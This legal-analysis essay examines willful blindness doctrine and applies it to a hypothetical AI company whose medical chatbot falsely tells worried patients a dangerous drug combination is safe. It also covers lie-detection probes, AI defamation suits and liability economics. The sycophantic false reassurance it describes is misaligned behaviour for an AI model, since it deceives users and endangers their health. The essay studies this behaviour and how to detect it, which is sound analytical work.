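Pentalpha's case was easier to decide because the company had arranged a patent search that was likely to fail. More often, a defendant has simply not asked questions. Posner (1990) dealt with such a defendant in *United States v. Giovanetti*, writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

Nicholas Janis, a gambler, rented out a house he partly owned in a Chicago suburb to a bookmaker he knew, supposedly for the bookmaker's recently divorced friend. A gambling ring used the house to take bets by telephone. Prosecutors charged Janis with aiding the ring, so they had to prove he knew how the ring would use the house. The trial judge gave what lawyers call the ostrich instruction, which told jurors they could find that Janis knew if he strongly suspected the truth and "shut his eyes for fear that he would learn".

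Posner held that the judge should not have given the ostrich instruction. The house stood a short way down a side street from the road that Janis took to work, and the government argued that he could easily have driven past it. Posner answered that not doing so showed only a lack of curiosity. The instruction would have been proper if the house had been on the main road and Janis had changed his route to avoid seeing it. The jury had to decide whether Janis knew what was going on there, and the instruction could lead them to convict him for being careless.

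Posner allowed for one intermediate case, in which the avoidance is "purely psychological" and the defendant cuts off his normal curiosity by an effort of will. His example was a man who must have believed that some scotch was stolen but resolutely refused to find out for sure. This could undermine much of the distinction, since someone who suppresses his curiosity looks just like someone who has none.

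Simons is troubled that the Seventh Circuit can treat a mere decision not to inquire as willful blindness, and he thinks *Global-Tech* seems to require affirmative steps to avoid knowledge. Posner later had doubts too. In a 2015 case about a man who smuggled money into Mexico, he called the phrase about willpower unnecessary folk psychology and admitted he had used it himself. The smuggler had no need to know where the money came from, so he was not willfully blind merely because he didn't ask. Posner added that failing to ask might still count as willful blindness where it is unnatural or violates a duty.

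Avoiding knowledge can therefore include omissions as well as actions. Sham's most damaging conduct was leaving a fact out when he briefed the attorney. But he had commissioned the inquiry himself, and the attorney was the one person whose job was to find the patent, so withholding the fact was closer to avoiding knowledge than to failing to ask.

Courts also disagree about whether a defendant's reason for avoiding the truth matters. According to Simons, the First and Eleventh Circuits appear to require that the defendant wanted to escape criminal liability. The Ninth Circuit does not, though it tries to exclude people who had no real choice. In a 2007 Ninth Circuit case, a driver said she first suspected there were drugs in her car when she was on a highway with no safe place to stop. Simons points out that the basic test in *Global-Tech* would cover even someone who avoided a fact for fear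 of violence.

### Civil cases about false statements

Some civil rules about false statements require less than willful blindness, with standards closer to the ordinary meaning of recklessness. In defamation cases brought by public figures or officials, for example, reckless disregard of the truth is enough. The Supreme Court defined that standard in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), which involved a Louisiana political candidate who had read on television a union member's false accusation that a deputy sheriff had taken money. The candidate had no personal knowledge of the matter and had not checked the accusation with other people at the union.

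The Court ruled for the candidate. To prove recklessness, the official had to show that the candidate "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the accusation. It was not enough that a reasonably careful person would have investigated. The justices acknowledged the objection that this test "puts a premium on ignorance" and encourages irresponsible publishers not to inquire. They accepted that drawback because they feared that a stricter rule would make people afraid to criticize officials. But a publisher could not avoid liability just by swearing that it acted in good faith if it had made the story up or had obvious reasons to distrust its source.

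In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court considered a newspaper that seemed to have taken advantage of that premium. The paper supported an incumbent judge in Ohio. Shortly before the election, it reported a woman's claim that his challenger, Daniel Connaughton, had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida for helping with an investigation that would embarrass the judge. Connaughton and several other witnesses denied it. The sister could have confirmed or refuted the story, but the paper never interviewed her. Connaughton also gave the paper tapes it had requested of a key interview with the two women, but nobody there listened to them.

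The Court upheld the verdict for Connaughton. It said that failing to investigate does not by itself prove recklessness, but "the purposeful avoidance of the truth is in a different category". The candidate in *St. Amant* had also not questioned obvious people. The Court treated the newspaper differently because the paper had already heard strong reasons to doubt the story, which made its failure to play a tape look deliberate.

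Congress went further in the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for payment. Since 1986, the statute has defined "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so judges do not have to stretch the word's meaning as Browning did.

The Supreme Court interpreted the definition in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Whistleblowers alleged that two pharmacy chains had reported high retail prices to government health programs as their "usual and customary" prices, while selling many of the same drugs to the public at a discount. A lower court had ruled for the chains because their reading of "usual and customary" was reasonable, whatever they had thought at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that liability depends on what a defendant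 believed when it made the claim, and that a reading its lawyers come up with later cannot excuse a claim the defendant thought was false.

Justice Clarence Thomas also wrote that a company is deliberately ignorant under the statute if it is aware of a substantial risk that its statement is false and intentionally avoids checking. It shows reckless disregard if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claim is false and submits the claim anyway. The Court did not decide whether a company could also be reckless for missing a risk so obvious that it should have seen it.

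| Rule | What the defendant must have thought | Must the defendant also have avoided the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| *Global-Tech* | The fact was highly probable | Yes, by deliberate actions |
| Model Penal Code 2.02(7) | The fact was highly probable, with no actual belief that it was untrue | No |
| Defamation of a public figure, where the speaker did not know | The statement was seriously doubtful | No, but avoidance is evidence of doubt |
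| False Claims Act, deliberate ignorance | There was a substantial risk of falsity | Yes, intentionally |
| False Claims Act, reckless disregard | There was a substantial and unjustifiable risk of falsity | No |

Every row begins with something the defendant suspected. To cover a company that had never looked closely enough to become suspicious, the law would need a negligence rule or a duty to investigate.

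### Whether chosen ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that a willfully blind person is as blameworthy as a knowing one. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, observes that they often invoke this "equal culpability thesis" but rarely examine it. A person who acts while nearly certain that he is doing wrong usually deserves more blame than one who sees only some risk. Simons compares a courier who is almost sure that his package contains drugs with one who puts the chance at 20%. A willfully blind courier is less sure than a knowing one, so if the two are equally to blame, something other than his degree of certainty must add to his blame.

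Husak and Callender think courts should not convict willfully ignorant defendants on the ground that they are as blameworthy as those who knew. They argue that some of these defendants do lack knowledge, and so have not committed a crime that requires it. Convicting them because their conduct is morally equivalent would be punishing by analogy. They note that Nazi law openly permitted judges to do this. They also doubt that the blame is always equal. According to Simons, they would require people in this position to take reasonable steps to learn the facts, and would punish those who failed to do so less severely than those who knew.

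Browning answered that the argument about analogy takes for granted the point in dispute, which is whether "knowingly" requires positive knowledge. If the word has long covered people who are aware of a high probability and avoid confirming it, convicting them involves no analogy. This answer works well for Jewell, who had every reason to believe that he was carrying marijuana. It is much weaker for the tourists with the suitcases, because in ordinary speech a person doesn't know something that he thinks is as likely to be false as true.

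Criminal defense lawyers rarely ask a client whether he did it, according to Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999). They ask what evidence the police have, and they cut the client off if he seems eager to confess. Luban says they do this to preserve deniability. He distinguishes two kinds of people who contrive not to know. The "fox" intends to go ahead whatever the truth is and wants an excuse in case he gets caught. Luban considers him at least as bad as a person who knows. The "ostrich" is hiding from a fact that might have stopped him, so Luban considers him weak and usually less culpable.

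This distinction is hard to apply because it depends on what someone would have done had he known, which he may not know himself. Jewell might have opened the compartment, seen 110 pounds of marijuana and walked away, or he might have driven on for his $100. Courts will seldom have good evidence on this question, though Pentalpha kept selling fryers after it heard about SEB's lawsuit, which suggests that knowing about the patent earlier would not have stopped it.

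Defense lawyers also pose a problem for any theory that looks only at motive. In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, Hellman (2009) argues that professional duties can justify a lawyer in not investigating doubts about a client's testimony, or a doctor in not investigating doubts about a patient's honesty. She would therefore ask whether the decision to remain ignorant was justified. If it was, the ignorance is not culpable, even if the person was glad of it.

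Sarch, in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), rejects all three of these accounts and bases his own on a duty of reasonable investigation. Webster, in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, summarizes Sarch's thesis as holding that, other things being equal, a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as one who knows if he is sufficiently culpable for failing to inform himself.

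The word "sufficiently" separates Sarch's view from Hellman's. In one of Sarch's examples, which Simons describes, a drug manufacturer suspects that its product may harm a small number of patients. It does not investigate, because a study would delay immediate and substantial benefits to many others. The decision may be wrong, but only narrowly, and Sarch does not think the company is as bad as one that sells the drug knowing that some patients will suffer severe harm. On Hellman's test, the company's ignorance is culpable if the decision is unjustified, even narrowly.

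Sarch's account handles the difficult examples best, but it demands a lot of jurors, who would have to decide what inquiries were reasonable and how bad it was not to make them. Those questions are much like the ones they answer in a negligence case. Sarch still requires the defendant to have suspected the truth, which distinguishes willful blindness from negligence in theory, but Posner worried in *Giovanetti* that jurors would confuse them in practice. Simons shares that worry. He thinks some version of the doctrine is justifiable in principle, but he would have courts narrow it significantly or, preferably, stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately and consistently.

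## Would willful blindness catch an AI developer that did not look?

*Global-Tech* requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a particular fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. For the medical chatbot, the fact is that it tells users a dangerous combination of two drugs is safe. A state court hearing the injured user's claim would not have to follow a patent case, but it would likely use *Global-Tech* as a model because it is the Supreme Court's fullest statement of the doctrine.

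How the company would fare depends on why it did not know. In each version below, the chatbot gives the same wrong answer and the same user ends up in hospital.

| What the company did | Did it believe the fact was highly probable? | Did it deliberately avoid learning it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never built tools to examine the model | Almost certainly not | Doubtful |
| Canceled an honesty evaluation after an employee's warning | Probably, if the warning was specific | Probably, depending on why it canceled |
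| Ran the evaluation, but had the results given orally to its lawyers | The people who heard them knew; its executives may only have suspected | Only the executives, if anyone |
| Chose a test too narrow to find the problem | Doubtful | Yes, if someone narrowed the test for that purpose |

### Never building the tools

Willful blindness would almost never catch a company that never built a probe. Its staff knew that chatbots make mistakes, and perhaps that theirs got 4% of medical questions wrong, but they had no reason to think about these two drugs. It is also doubtful that not building a probe counts as avoidance, because it closely resembles the landlord's failure to drive past his rented house in *Giovanetti*, which Posner attributed to a lack of curiosity.

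The user's lawyers would look for a rejected proposal to build the tools, and for the reasons it was rejected. A company that already used probes to study its model's coding, but had refused to try one on medical answers, would look worse than a company with no interpretability staff. But even a memo with the line "if we build this, we'll have to fix what it finds" would prove only that the company avoided looking. The memo's author expected to find problems somewhere, but may not have thought it highly probable that the chatbot was wrong about this pair of drugs.

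### Canceling after a warning

Suppose an employee writes to the head of product that the chatbot told her the two drugs were safe together, that her pharmacology textbook disagrees, and that Monday's honesty evaluation should cover the question, and he then cancels the evaluation. Of the four cases, this is the strongest for willful blindness, because canceling is an act and he did it right after being given a reason for suspicion. Similarly, the Ohio newspaper in *Harte-Hanks* did not play the tapes after several people had denied its story.

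What he believed depends on what she wrote and how he understood it. If she wrote only that the model tends to tell anxious patients what they want to hear, he learned about a general tendency but nothing about these drugs. He may also have thought she had misread the textbook. Managers also cancel evaluations for ordinary reasons, such as a late release. Useful evidence would include whether he canceled other evaluations that week, whether he put the question to a pharmacist, and whether he told her to stop writing such things down.

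A very specific warning could make the doctrine unnecessary. If she attached the chatbot's answer and the textbook page, a jury could find that he actually knew. Kennedy thought juries should handle most of these cases that way.

### Giving the results to lawyers

If the company runs the evaluation and an engineer reads the results to its lawyers over the phone, the engineer and the lawyers know about the drugs. Willful blindness is mostly the wrong doctrine here, because they learned the results and only avoided making a record. The user's difficulty is proving what they knew.

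Attorney-client privilege would give the company only limited help. It protects what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it does not protect the underlying facts. The engineer could refuse to repeat what she told the lawyers, but she would still have to answer questions under oath about what the chatbot said when she tested it. Computing logs would show that the test ran. If the company kept that version of the model, the user's expert could run the test again.

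Willful blindness is harder to prove against the executives. If they sent the results to the lawyers to avoid hearing them, they took a deliberate step, and the dispute would be about what they suspected. If engineers normally email their results to everyone, an order to handle this one evaluation by phone would suggest that the executives expected bad news. A standing policy of sending all safety results to lawyers would be weak evidence that they suspected any particular fact.

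### Choosing a test that would miss the problem

Pentalpha commissioned a patent search but withheld the fact that would have made the search effective. A chatbot company could do something similar. It could get a clean score by testing its model only on neutral exam questions, which the model answers correctly, and leaving out questions from worried patients, whom the model falsely reassures.

That is deliberate avoidance if whoever chose the questions was trying to miss the problem. But every test leaves something out, usually by oversight or to save money. If the designers had seen no alarming complaint or early result, they may have honestly concluded from the clean score that the chatbot was safe, and the user would have at most a negligence claim. Earlier drafts of the test would be the best evidence. If a draft included anxious patients, the chatbot got some of their questions wrong,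 and someone removed those questions before the official run, the company's conduct would closely resemble Pentalpha's.

### Knowing that some answers are false and knowing which

The belief requirement causes most of the difficulty, because a company can be certain that its chatbot says false things without any idea which ones. Courts have already faced this problem with websites.

In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), eBay knew that some of the Tiffany jewelry for sale on its site was counterfeit. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this general knowledge did not make eBay liable for its sellers' trademark infringement. To be liable, eBay had to know which listings were fake, and it took listings down when Tiffany reported them. The court added that a company with reason to suspect counterfeiting may not look the other way to avoid learning about particular sales.

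The same court took a similar approach to copyright in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). A federal statute protects websites that host users' files, provided they remove infringing material once they know about it. Courts have read this condition to require knowledge of specific infringing activity, as Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material, but the court held that such estimates alone did not show knowledge of any particular infringement. It accepted that willful blindness could show such knowledge in some cases.

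The Supreme Court faced a related problem in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where it declined to hold social media companies liable for helping the terrorist group ISIS. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) attributes the decision partly to the difficulty of determining whether the companies knew their platforms were aiding the specific act in question.

If courts treated chatbots the same way, a company could know that most of its chatbot's answers to some kind of question were false and still not know that any particular answer was. But part of the reasoning in the website cases doesn't apply to chatbots. Ochoa points out that under the copyright statute, websites need not monitor their services or look for infringement, which they would have had to do if general knowledge were enough. Congress has passed no comparable statute for companies whose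 own chatbots give medical advice. YouTube was also dealing with files from millions of strangers, whereas a chatbot company can ask its own model the same question again.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

The copyright cases matter less after *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a contractor working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used to infringe copyrights. Sony pointed out that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

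The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Copyright owners can prove that intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

Willful blindness is now close to irrelevant for this kind of claim, because it substitutes for knowledge, and knowledge alone no longer makes a company liable. That is also the only reason companies have less incentive to avoid knowing. Ochoa predicts that trademark defendants will try to use the decision to narrow their liability too, which could supersede *Tiffany*.

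*Cox* should have little effect on cases about false statements. Cox supplied internet connections that other people used to break the law, but the chatbot company's own software composed the advice about the drugs. *Cox* would matter more if a user deliberately used a chatbot to infringe copyrights. The decision did not overrule *Global-Tech*, so willful blindness can still satisfy rules that require knowledge.

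### Whether a probe score amounts to a belief

A probe can make general knowledge more specific, because it scores each answer separately. Whether a flagged answer is probably a contradiction of the model's belief depends on how likely that was before the flag:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (share of contradictions caught ÷ false-alarm rate).

The Apollo probe caught 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a flag from it would multiply the odds by 73.2. But researchers had told the model to tell those lies. Another detector, tested on a smaller model, flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies. A flag from a probe with that detection rate would multiply the odds by 9 if its false-alarm rate were also 1%. The starting chances in this table are invented.

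| Chance of a contradiction before the flag | After a flag from the stronger probe | After a flag from the weaker probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (routine monitoring of all answers) | 7% | 1% |
| 1% (monitoring of a troublesome topic) | 43% | 8% |
| 20% (an engineer has raised a specific concern) | 95% | 69% |

If a "high probability" means more than 50%, as Simons infers, no single flag from routine monitoring is enough, because most flags are false alarms. Yet the company would be practically certain that hundreds of the answers flagged each day contradicted what the model believed. Like YouTube, it would have a reliable estimate of the total without knowing which cases were real. After a specific warning, a flag from either probe would raise the probability above 50%. A flag from the stronger probe does this whenever the probability before the flag is above about 1.3%.

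A contradiction between what the model says and what it believes doesn't prove that the statement is false, because the belief could be mistaken. If the model's neutral answers are right 96% of the time, a 95% chance of a contradiction becomes roughly a 91% chance that the drugs are dangerous together, which would satisfy any reading of "high probability".

*Global-Tech* also requires that the defendant actually held the belief. A score in an unread log is not anyone's belief, however high the score is, so the user would need evidence that some person saw the flag and understood roughly what it meant. This gives a company a reason to leave its logs unread. Deciding not to read them could be the deliberate step, but only if the person who decided already suspected a specific problem.

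### How courts have treated knowledge in AI defamation suits

The closest decisions so far come from lawsuits by people and businesses over false statements about themselves. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but after he tried again it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The lawsuit contained no such accusation, and Riehl realized within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up.

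Walters was a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). He relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT could be wrong. In one filing, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusts ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

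Judge Tracie Cason found that Walters had produced nothing to show that anybody at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" this answer was probably wrong, as quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). She also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make mistakes, writing that such a rule would amount to strict liability (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog).

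In *Walters*, the lawsuit ChatGPT was asked about was more recent than its training data, so the model probably had no belief about it for an honesty evaluation to find. But in the drug example, neutral questioning would have been a way of knowing. A future plaintiff could quote Cason's phrase against a developer that had an easy test and didn't use it, although actual malice would still depend on what somebody at the company believed.

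Cason also relied on expert testimony, which Walters did not try to rebut, that OpenAI led the industry in its efforts to reduce such errors. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the opinion implies that such efforts rule out actual malice altogether. That rule would encourage developers to work on accuracy, but it would also protect a developer that tested everything except the one thing it was worried about.

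According to AEI, OpenAI argued that nobody there was aware of the output before Riehl saw it. But that is true of nearly every chatbot answer, because no employee reads it before the user does. If the law required advance knowledge of the exact answer, no developer would ever have it. A more workable test would be whether the developer knew that its model kept producing a particular falsehood.

A person who finds such a falsehood can tell the company about it, as the plaintiff did in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, says Google's AI products falsely reported that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he took part in the January 6 riot, among other things. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters he wrote on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters,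 beginning two days after the second. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026.

The court said that Starbuck must eventually show that the people responsible for the statements had the required state of mind. He therefore can't win by adding together what different employees knew, as the collective knowledge theory would allow. Google argued that he had notified its lawyers, not the engineers responsible for its AI. The court would not rule out that the lawyers were among the people responsible, because creating and managing such a product is a team effort.

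At this stage, that should only slightly worry a company that plans to keep its test results with its lawyers, because Delaware lets a complaint proceed if success is possible, and the judge had not seen the letters. She even counted in Starbuck's favor his allegation that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Models' admissions can be wrong even in controlled tests, so this one may be weak evidence once experts examine it.

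Complaints work better for defamation than for medical advice. Starbuck knows whether he was at the Capitol on January 6, but the user with the two prescriptions asked the chatbot because she didn't know the answer. She had no sign of an error until she started bleeding.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, is suing Google over an AI Overview, an AI-written summary shown with search results. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had canceled contracts after seeing in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, so the ruling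 did not concern what Google knew. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that *Walters* did not settle what happens when readers don't realize that a statement is invented, a question that both Wolf River's case and Starbuck's could decide.

A German court has been more willing to hold Google responsible. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that in May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition. Google had kept showing a similar answer after the companies concerned sent it a formal legal warning. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the judges treated the overview as a self-contained statement and that Google planned to appeal. An order to stop making a statement governs future conduct, so what Google's staff believed earlier matters much less than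 it would in an American claim for damages.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If the California court allows a negligence claim over such advice, he won't have to prove that OpenAI knew the advice was wrong.

### Opaque models and human conduct

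Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that legal tests of intent fail when nobody can see how an AI system reaches its decisions. Those tests depend on why a person acted and what he expected to happen. If a developer gives a system a broad goal and the system finds its own way of achieving it, the developer's instructions may not explain the harm. A court then has little evidence that anyone intended the result, and may be unable to say that anyone should have foreseen it. The medical chatbot fits this description quite well, because the company rewarded answers that patients found reassuring and nobody there asked for false ones.

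But willful blindness concerns people's minds, and courts can infer what people thought from what they did, as the Supreme Court did with Pentalpha. *Operational Agency* takes a similar approach to opacity, treating a system's observable features, including its safety architecture, as evidence of fault in the people who built it. A judge who understood nothing about the model's internals could still ask whether the company had any process for comparing the chatbot's reassuring answers with its neutral ones.

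This reply is convincing for the canceled evaluation and the phone call to the lawyers, because the people involved will have left evidence of their thinking. It is much weaker against the company that never built the tools. Missing safety features show carelessness, which is a reason to hold the company liable for negligence, but they don't show that anyone suspected the truth. Bathaee's own remedy might cover that company. He opposed both strict liability and detailed transparency standards, and proposed a sliding scale on which courts would relax the intent requirement for systems that are opaque or run without human supervision. A developer would then gain less by leaving its model unexamined, though the court would no longer be asking whether the developer knew.

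## Why can a liability rule make ignorance cheaper than knowledge?

Willful blindness rarely covers a developer that never became suspicious, so under a knowledge-based rule such a developer usually pays nothing for its chatbot's falsehoods. A developer that tests for falsehoods has to pay for the test, for repairing what it finds, and for any injury the repair fails to prevent. A short calculation, with invented figures in millions of dollars, shows which quantities matter most to whether testing still makes financial sense.

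### The costs of looking and not looking

Before release, the medical chatbot company wonders whether its product has a serious flaw, such as a tendency to tell patients that dangerous drug combinations are safe.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the flaw exists | 0.2 |
| h | Chance that the flaw, if left alone, leads to a successful lawsuit | 0.5 |
| K | What the company pays if it loses and it knew about the flaw | 100 |
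| U | What the company pays if it loses and it did not know | Depends on the rule |
| c | Cost of looking | 1 |
| f | Cost of repairing the flaw | 5 |
| r | Share of the risk that remains after the repair | 0.1 |

A company that looks always pays for the test. One time in five it finds the flaw, pays for the repair, and still faces a tenth of the original risk, now as a company that knew:

cost of looking = c + q(f + rhK) = 1 + 0.2 × (5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100) = 3.

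(Leaving a known flaw alone would cost hK, or 50, so a company that finds one will repair it.) A company that doesn't look pays only if the flaw exists and somebody sues successfully:

cost of not looking = qhU = 0.1 × U.

Looking therefore pays when U is more than 30.

Looking for the flaw is worthwhile for users. Suppose the flaw has a 50% chance of causing 100 in injuries. An unexamined chatbot then causes 10 in harm on average. Looking and repairing costs 2 on average and reduces the average harm to 1, a net saving of 7, so a good liability rule would lead the company to look.

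### When ignorance is free

Under a pure knowledge-based rule, U is zero. Looking costs 3 and not looking costs nothing, so a company that cares only about money won't look.

Willful blindness could change this. If w is the chance that a court treats not looking as knowledge, the expected cost of not looking is qhwK, or 10w. That exceeds 3 only if w is above 30%.

Cheaper tests have a limited effect. Even if testing were free, w would still have to be more than 20%, because a company that finds a flaw has to pay for the repair and risks the heavier penalty if the repair fails.

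A warning makes more difference. Suppose an employee's report raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 90%. Looking then costs 10 and not looking costs 45w, so looking is cheaper once w is above about 22%. If the chance of a flaw were only 5%, w would have to be above 60%. Courts are also much more likely to find willful blindness after a specific warning, so the doctrine can discourage a company from canceling a test but gives it very little reason to start one.

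Raising the penalty for knowing falsehoods can strengthen the incentive not to look. If w is 5%, doubling K to 200 raises the cost of not looking from 0.5 to 1, but it raises the cost of looking from 3 to 4. A higher penalty favors looking only if courts treat not looking as knowledge more often than repairs fail (w is greater than r).

### When ignorance also costs something

If U is 40, not looking costs 4, so the company saves 1 by looking. The penalty for a company that knew is still two and a half times the penalty for one that didn't, which suggests that legislators can punish knowing falsehoods more severely without discouraging tests, as long as ignorant companies also pay enough.

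Negligence law can produce a figure like 40, for instance if 40% of juries blame a company for not testing and those juries award 100. The figure depends largely on how courts treat the decision not to look. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares strict liability with several versions of negligence, and *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes the results. The table below applies them to the chatbot company. It assumes that under negligence a company that looks and repairs has been careful enough, so it owes nothing for the remaining risk.

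| Rule | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking | Shavell's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 3 | Companies look when they should |
| Negligence, judged by what the company actually knew | 0 | 2 | Companies look too little |
| Negligence, counting an unreasonable failure to look | 10 | 2 | Companies look when they should |
| Negligence, judged as if the company had looked, whether or not looking was worthwhile | 10 | 2 | Companies look too much |

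A negligence rule works like a knowledge-based rule if the court considers only whether the company acted sensibly on what it knew. The company had no sign of the drug problem, so it acted reasonably in leaving the problem alone. Negligence encourages testing only if the court asks whether the company should have looked.

A liability rule can also encourage too much testing. Suppose looking cost 8.5 instead of 1. Under the last rule in the table, the company would still look, since looking and repairing would cost it 9.5 and not looking would cost it 10. But users would still suffer an average of 1 in harm after the repair, so the total cost would be 10.5, more than the 10 of harm from leaving the chatbot unexamined. Strict liability avoids this mistake because the company pays for the remaining harm too.

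### Strict liability when victims can't prove their case

Under strict liability, K and U are both 100. Looking costs the company 3 and not looking costs it 10, so it should look. This assumes that injured users can win their lawsuits just as easily when the company has done no research.

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that for many products, victims can't get the evidence they need from anyone but the manufacturer, and that Shavell was mistaken to assume they could. The paper concerns chemicals that may cause cancer or other illnesses decades after exposure. To win, a victim needs scientific research showing that the product can cause an illness like hers. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, partly because the law often protects a product's composition as a trade secret. If the manufacturer does none, probably nobody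 will, and the victim has no case. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance".

Suppose, then, that h falls to 0.05 when the company has not looked. Not looking costs 0.2 × 0.05 × 100, or 1. Looking still costs 3, because the company's findings give victims the evidence they lacked and raise h back to 0.5. Ignorance is cheaper again, even though liability under the rule does not depend on what the company knew. Looking would be cheaper only if victims had more than a 15% chance of winning without the company's research.

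The other half of Wagner's argument is what she calls the "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose testing was as good as the science of its day, which should reward testing. But plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue, so they can avoid the states that offer this defense. The standard is also vague. If a jury decides that a testing program fell slightly short, the company loses the defense, and the victim can use any bad results against the company. A manufacturer may reasonably conclude that a good but imperfect testing program is worse for it than no program.

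Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer, and she complains that courts make victims bear the consequences of both. Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes its answer when a patient sounds worried, even if science may be unable to tell whether a language model really believes anything.

Her theory fits some chatbot injuries much better than others, because she limits it to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. The user who bled after combining two drugs fell ill soon after the advice, has the conversation on her phone, and can find a doctor to explain the bleeding, so her chance of winning doesn't depend much on the company's research. But if a chatbot slightly understated the risks of a popular supplement to a million people, hardly any of them could trace a heart attack ten years later to what it told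 them.

Outsiders can also investigate a chatbot more easily than a secret chemical, because anyone with an account can ask it neutral questions. They lose that option once the company replaces the underlying model.

### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that requiring companies to publish whatever they find can backfire if they remain free not to look.

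In one model of disclosure, each firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers are somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, but they can't tell whether it found something bad or never tested, so it loses less business by staying silent than by disclosing a bad result. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests has to publish bad results too. Testing is then worth less to the firm, and fewer firms do it.

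Suppose the test costs the chatbot company 1 and has an 80% chance of a clean result. Advertising a clean result would add 2 in profit, while publishing a bad one would cost 6 in lost sales. To isolate the effect on sales, this example ignores repairs and lawsuits and holds customers' reaction to silence fixed. If the company can hide a bad result, testing gains it 0.8 × 2 − 1, or 0.6 on average. If it must publish everything, the 20% chance of losing 6 takes away another 1.2 on average. Testing then loses it 0.6, so it won't test and customers will learn nothing.

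Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more. They reach the same conclusion when firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the choice makes no difference, because customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is. That is hard to believe of people asking about their prescriptions, who would much rather stay out of hospital than be compensated for ending up there.

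Their argument is about mandatory disclosure on its own. They accept that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also make them disclose the results, but they doubt that regulators know enough to control testing well. They also assume that the state has some chance of discovering whether a firm has tested. This is harder to discover if the firm's engineers report results to its lawyers by phone rather than in writing.

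### How insurance changes the incentive

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to Shavell's analysis and find that a cautious company may then prefer not to learn about its risks, even under strict liability and even if learning about them is free.

The problem arises when tests reveal risks that companies can't do much about. Suppose testing is free, but a repair removes only a fifth of the risk. Under strict liability, a company that doesn't test can buy full insurance for a premium of 10, which equals its average loss. A company that tests pays nothing if it finds no flaw. If it finds one, it pays 5 for the repair and a premium of 40 for the risk that remains. The company that tests pays 9 on average, but it has a one-in-five chance of paying 45, so some companies would rather pay the certain 10.

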